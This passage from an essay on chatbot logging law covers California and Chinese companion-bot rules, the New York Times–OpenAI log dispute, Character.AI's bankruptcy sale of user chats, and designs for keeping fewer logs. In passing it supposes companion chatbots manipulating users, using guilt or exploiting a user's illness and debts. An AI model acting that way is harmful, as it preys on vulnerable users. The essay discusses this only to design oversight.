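California requires much less. Its law, as enacted in 2025, requires companion-chatbot companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports cannot include personal information, so they pose little risk to privacy, but the number of referrals is hard to interpret. If a company's referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000 in a year, more users may be in crisis, the software may have become better at recognising them, or the app may have twice as many users. The count also would not show whether an app uses guilt to keep people talking.

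China's rules require companies to intervene in the conversation itself. Five government bodies published them in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Companies must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The rules cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer service, so a shopping chatbot like Anna's would probably not be covered.

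A company cannot detect distress without analysing what users write, so these protections involve some surveillance even if no authority reads the conversations. The rules also promise users full control over their personal data, which would limit any archive that users could delete. Some companies chose to withdraw features. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that both chatbots removed agents users had created before the rules took effect.

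### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

Once a log exists, people can demand it for purposes that users never considered. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their journalism, and they sought ChatGPT conversations to check whether the chatbot reproduced their articles. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had deleted themselves. That general duty ended in September 2025.

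Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that the publishers suing OpenAI first asked for 120 million conversations, and the two sides settled on 20 million. OpenAI handed them over in December 2025, reportedly with so many redactions that the court called the sample unusable. The publishers also allege that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own copyright checks before the lawsuit.

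In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its search tools for two years (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

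Redaction would be harder for an authority looking for manipulation. It could remove a user's name and address without losing much. But if it also removed mentions of her illness, debts and recent divorce, it might delete the details that the chatbot had exploited. Leaving them in could let somebody recognise her.

A company can say that searching its own data is impossible or too expensive, and an outsider can't easily check. So a logging law would have to specify a searchable format and let officials test the search themselves.

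### Chat histories in a bankruptcy sale

Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed sale included the conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

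The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order letting the chats move without further consent from users. Hong reports that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. Forty-two attorneys general objected that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) notes that the company maintained its privacy policy already allowed the transfer.

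The objections may have had some effect. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general. On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and that the sale would not include accounts or data of users under 18. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling data to a data buyer and says it will transfer adults' chats so that those users can keep using their accounts. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

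Character.AI kept these conversations to run its service, although no AI authority required it to. How much a logging duty would add to the privacy risk therefore depends on what a company would otherwise delete. The law could even reduce the risk for an app that already stores years of chats, by requiring separate storage and forbidding a buyer to use the inspection copy. But it would create a new risk for a service that deletes each conversation at midnight.

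### Who else might read the log

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The possibility that an authority might one day want the data is a weak justification for keeping everyone's conversations. A law that specifies the harm it addresses, the data companies must keep and when they must delete it would be easier to defend, although courts could still find it disproportionate.

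People may also stop asking questions if they expect an official to read them. Brinsa gives the example of a teenager who would have to clear every question about her body with the parent she is embarrassed to ask. Someone thinking of leaving a violent partner or reporting an employer has similar reasons not to ask. If the most vulnerable users stay away, the log will contain fewer of the conversations an authority most needs to examine.

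Every copy of a log is another that thieves can steal or careless employees can expose. Phillips compares companion apps with 23andMe, a genetic testing company that suffered a data breach before it went bankrupt. Users can also be distressed when authorised people read their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent.

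A consumer authority may promise to look only for manipulation, but police, immigration officials or intelligence services could ask for the same archive. Parliament can forbid them access, but a later parliament can reverse that decision. Deleting the conversations protects users against both possibilities but also destroys the evidence.

Some conversations never reach a provider. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers, and run it at home. A logging law could cover these conversations only by requiring people's devices to keep records about them, which would be far more intrusive than requiring a shop to keep business records. Auditors could better check these models through test conversations, since they can download the same model and examine any instructions supplied with it.

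### Four ways to keep less

A log need not be a permanent archive of everything. Four designs reduce the privacy cost, and each makes some investigations harder.

| Design | Privacy benefit | Cost to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Old conversations disappear | Harm that builds slowly may leave no full record |
| Sampled retention | The company keeps few conversations | A particular customer's conversation is probably gone |
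| Sealed logs | Staff and buyers cannot browse them | Officials need an order, and perhaps a suspicion, to open them |
| Analysis on the provider's premises | Transcripts stay with the company | Officials depend on its computers and cooperation |

If companies keep logs only briefly, the logs may be deleted before a slow complaint procedure ends. Under the EU's new deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases, authorities have up to twelve weeks to forward a complaint and confirm which authority will lead the case. If a similar procedure applied to chatbots and companies kept logs for 26 weeks, the lead authority could have only 14 weeks left before the logs were deleted, even if the customer complained on the day of the conversation. A rule that froze the relevant records as soon as a complaint arrived would solve this for people who complain, but it would not preserve records of harms that nobody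 notices.

Sampling reduces the size of the archive, but the sampling method affects whose privacy is at risk. If a companion app keeps a random 1% of conversations, someone with 500 a year is almost certain to have at least one in the archive. If it instead keeps the full histories of a random 1% of users, 99% of people have nothing in the archive, and reviewers can follow the other 1% over time. Those full histories would need much stronger protection.

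Sealing the logs would help guard against misuse by the company and its successors. The company would encrypt each day's records so that opening them required two keys, one held by the company and one by a court or independent body. It could also send the authority a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one word is altered. The authority could later use the hash to check that the company had not edited the records, and the hash itself would not reveal the conversations. Neither measure would protect against a company that left out an instruction before sealing the file.

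Officials can analyze data on the provider's premises by running their own software on the company's computers and taking away only totals. This works only if they can check that the data is complete. The dispute over OpenAI's search tools suggests how much trouble a company could cause if no one else knew what its systems held.

A sensible law could combine these designs. Companies would keep instructions, objectives, model versions and experimental results for five years, seal a small random sample of conversations for one year, and delete the rest on their usual schedule unless a complaint required them to be kept. An authority could then investigate a practice without companies having to retain everyone's private conversations, though the records would not prove what happened to every customer. Small shops would need a simple standard format, perhaps supplied by the company that rents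 them the model, because designing their own could cost more than their chatbot.

### A record needs a reader

Banks had extensive records of the chat rooms in which currency traders shared confidential information about clients' orders. The FCA found that poor controls had allowed misconduct at five banks to continue from 2008 to 2013, and it fined them £1.1 billion in November 2014. The messages became powerful evidence once investigators read them, but keeping them had not stopped the misconduct.

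Chatbot logs would be much larger. Reading the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case at five minutes each would take one person about a thousand years of full-time work. Software can narrow the search. But an authority that could inspect logs but had no extra staff might still open them only after somebody complained, and so miss the same harms as before.

Reading instructions takes much less time. If an official needs ten minutes to read each company's current instructions, 1,000 hours are enough to check 6,000 companies. The law could require the authority to pick companies at random every few months, read their instructions and unseal some of the matching conversations, without waiting for suspicion. If Anna's bookshop were picked and had recorded its instruction honestly, an official could find the instruction in those ten minutes.
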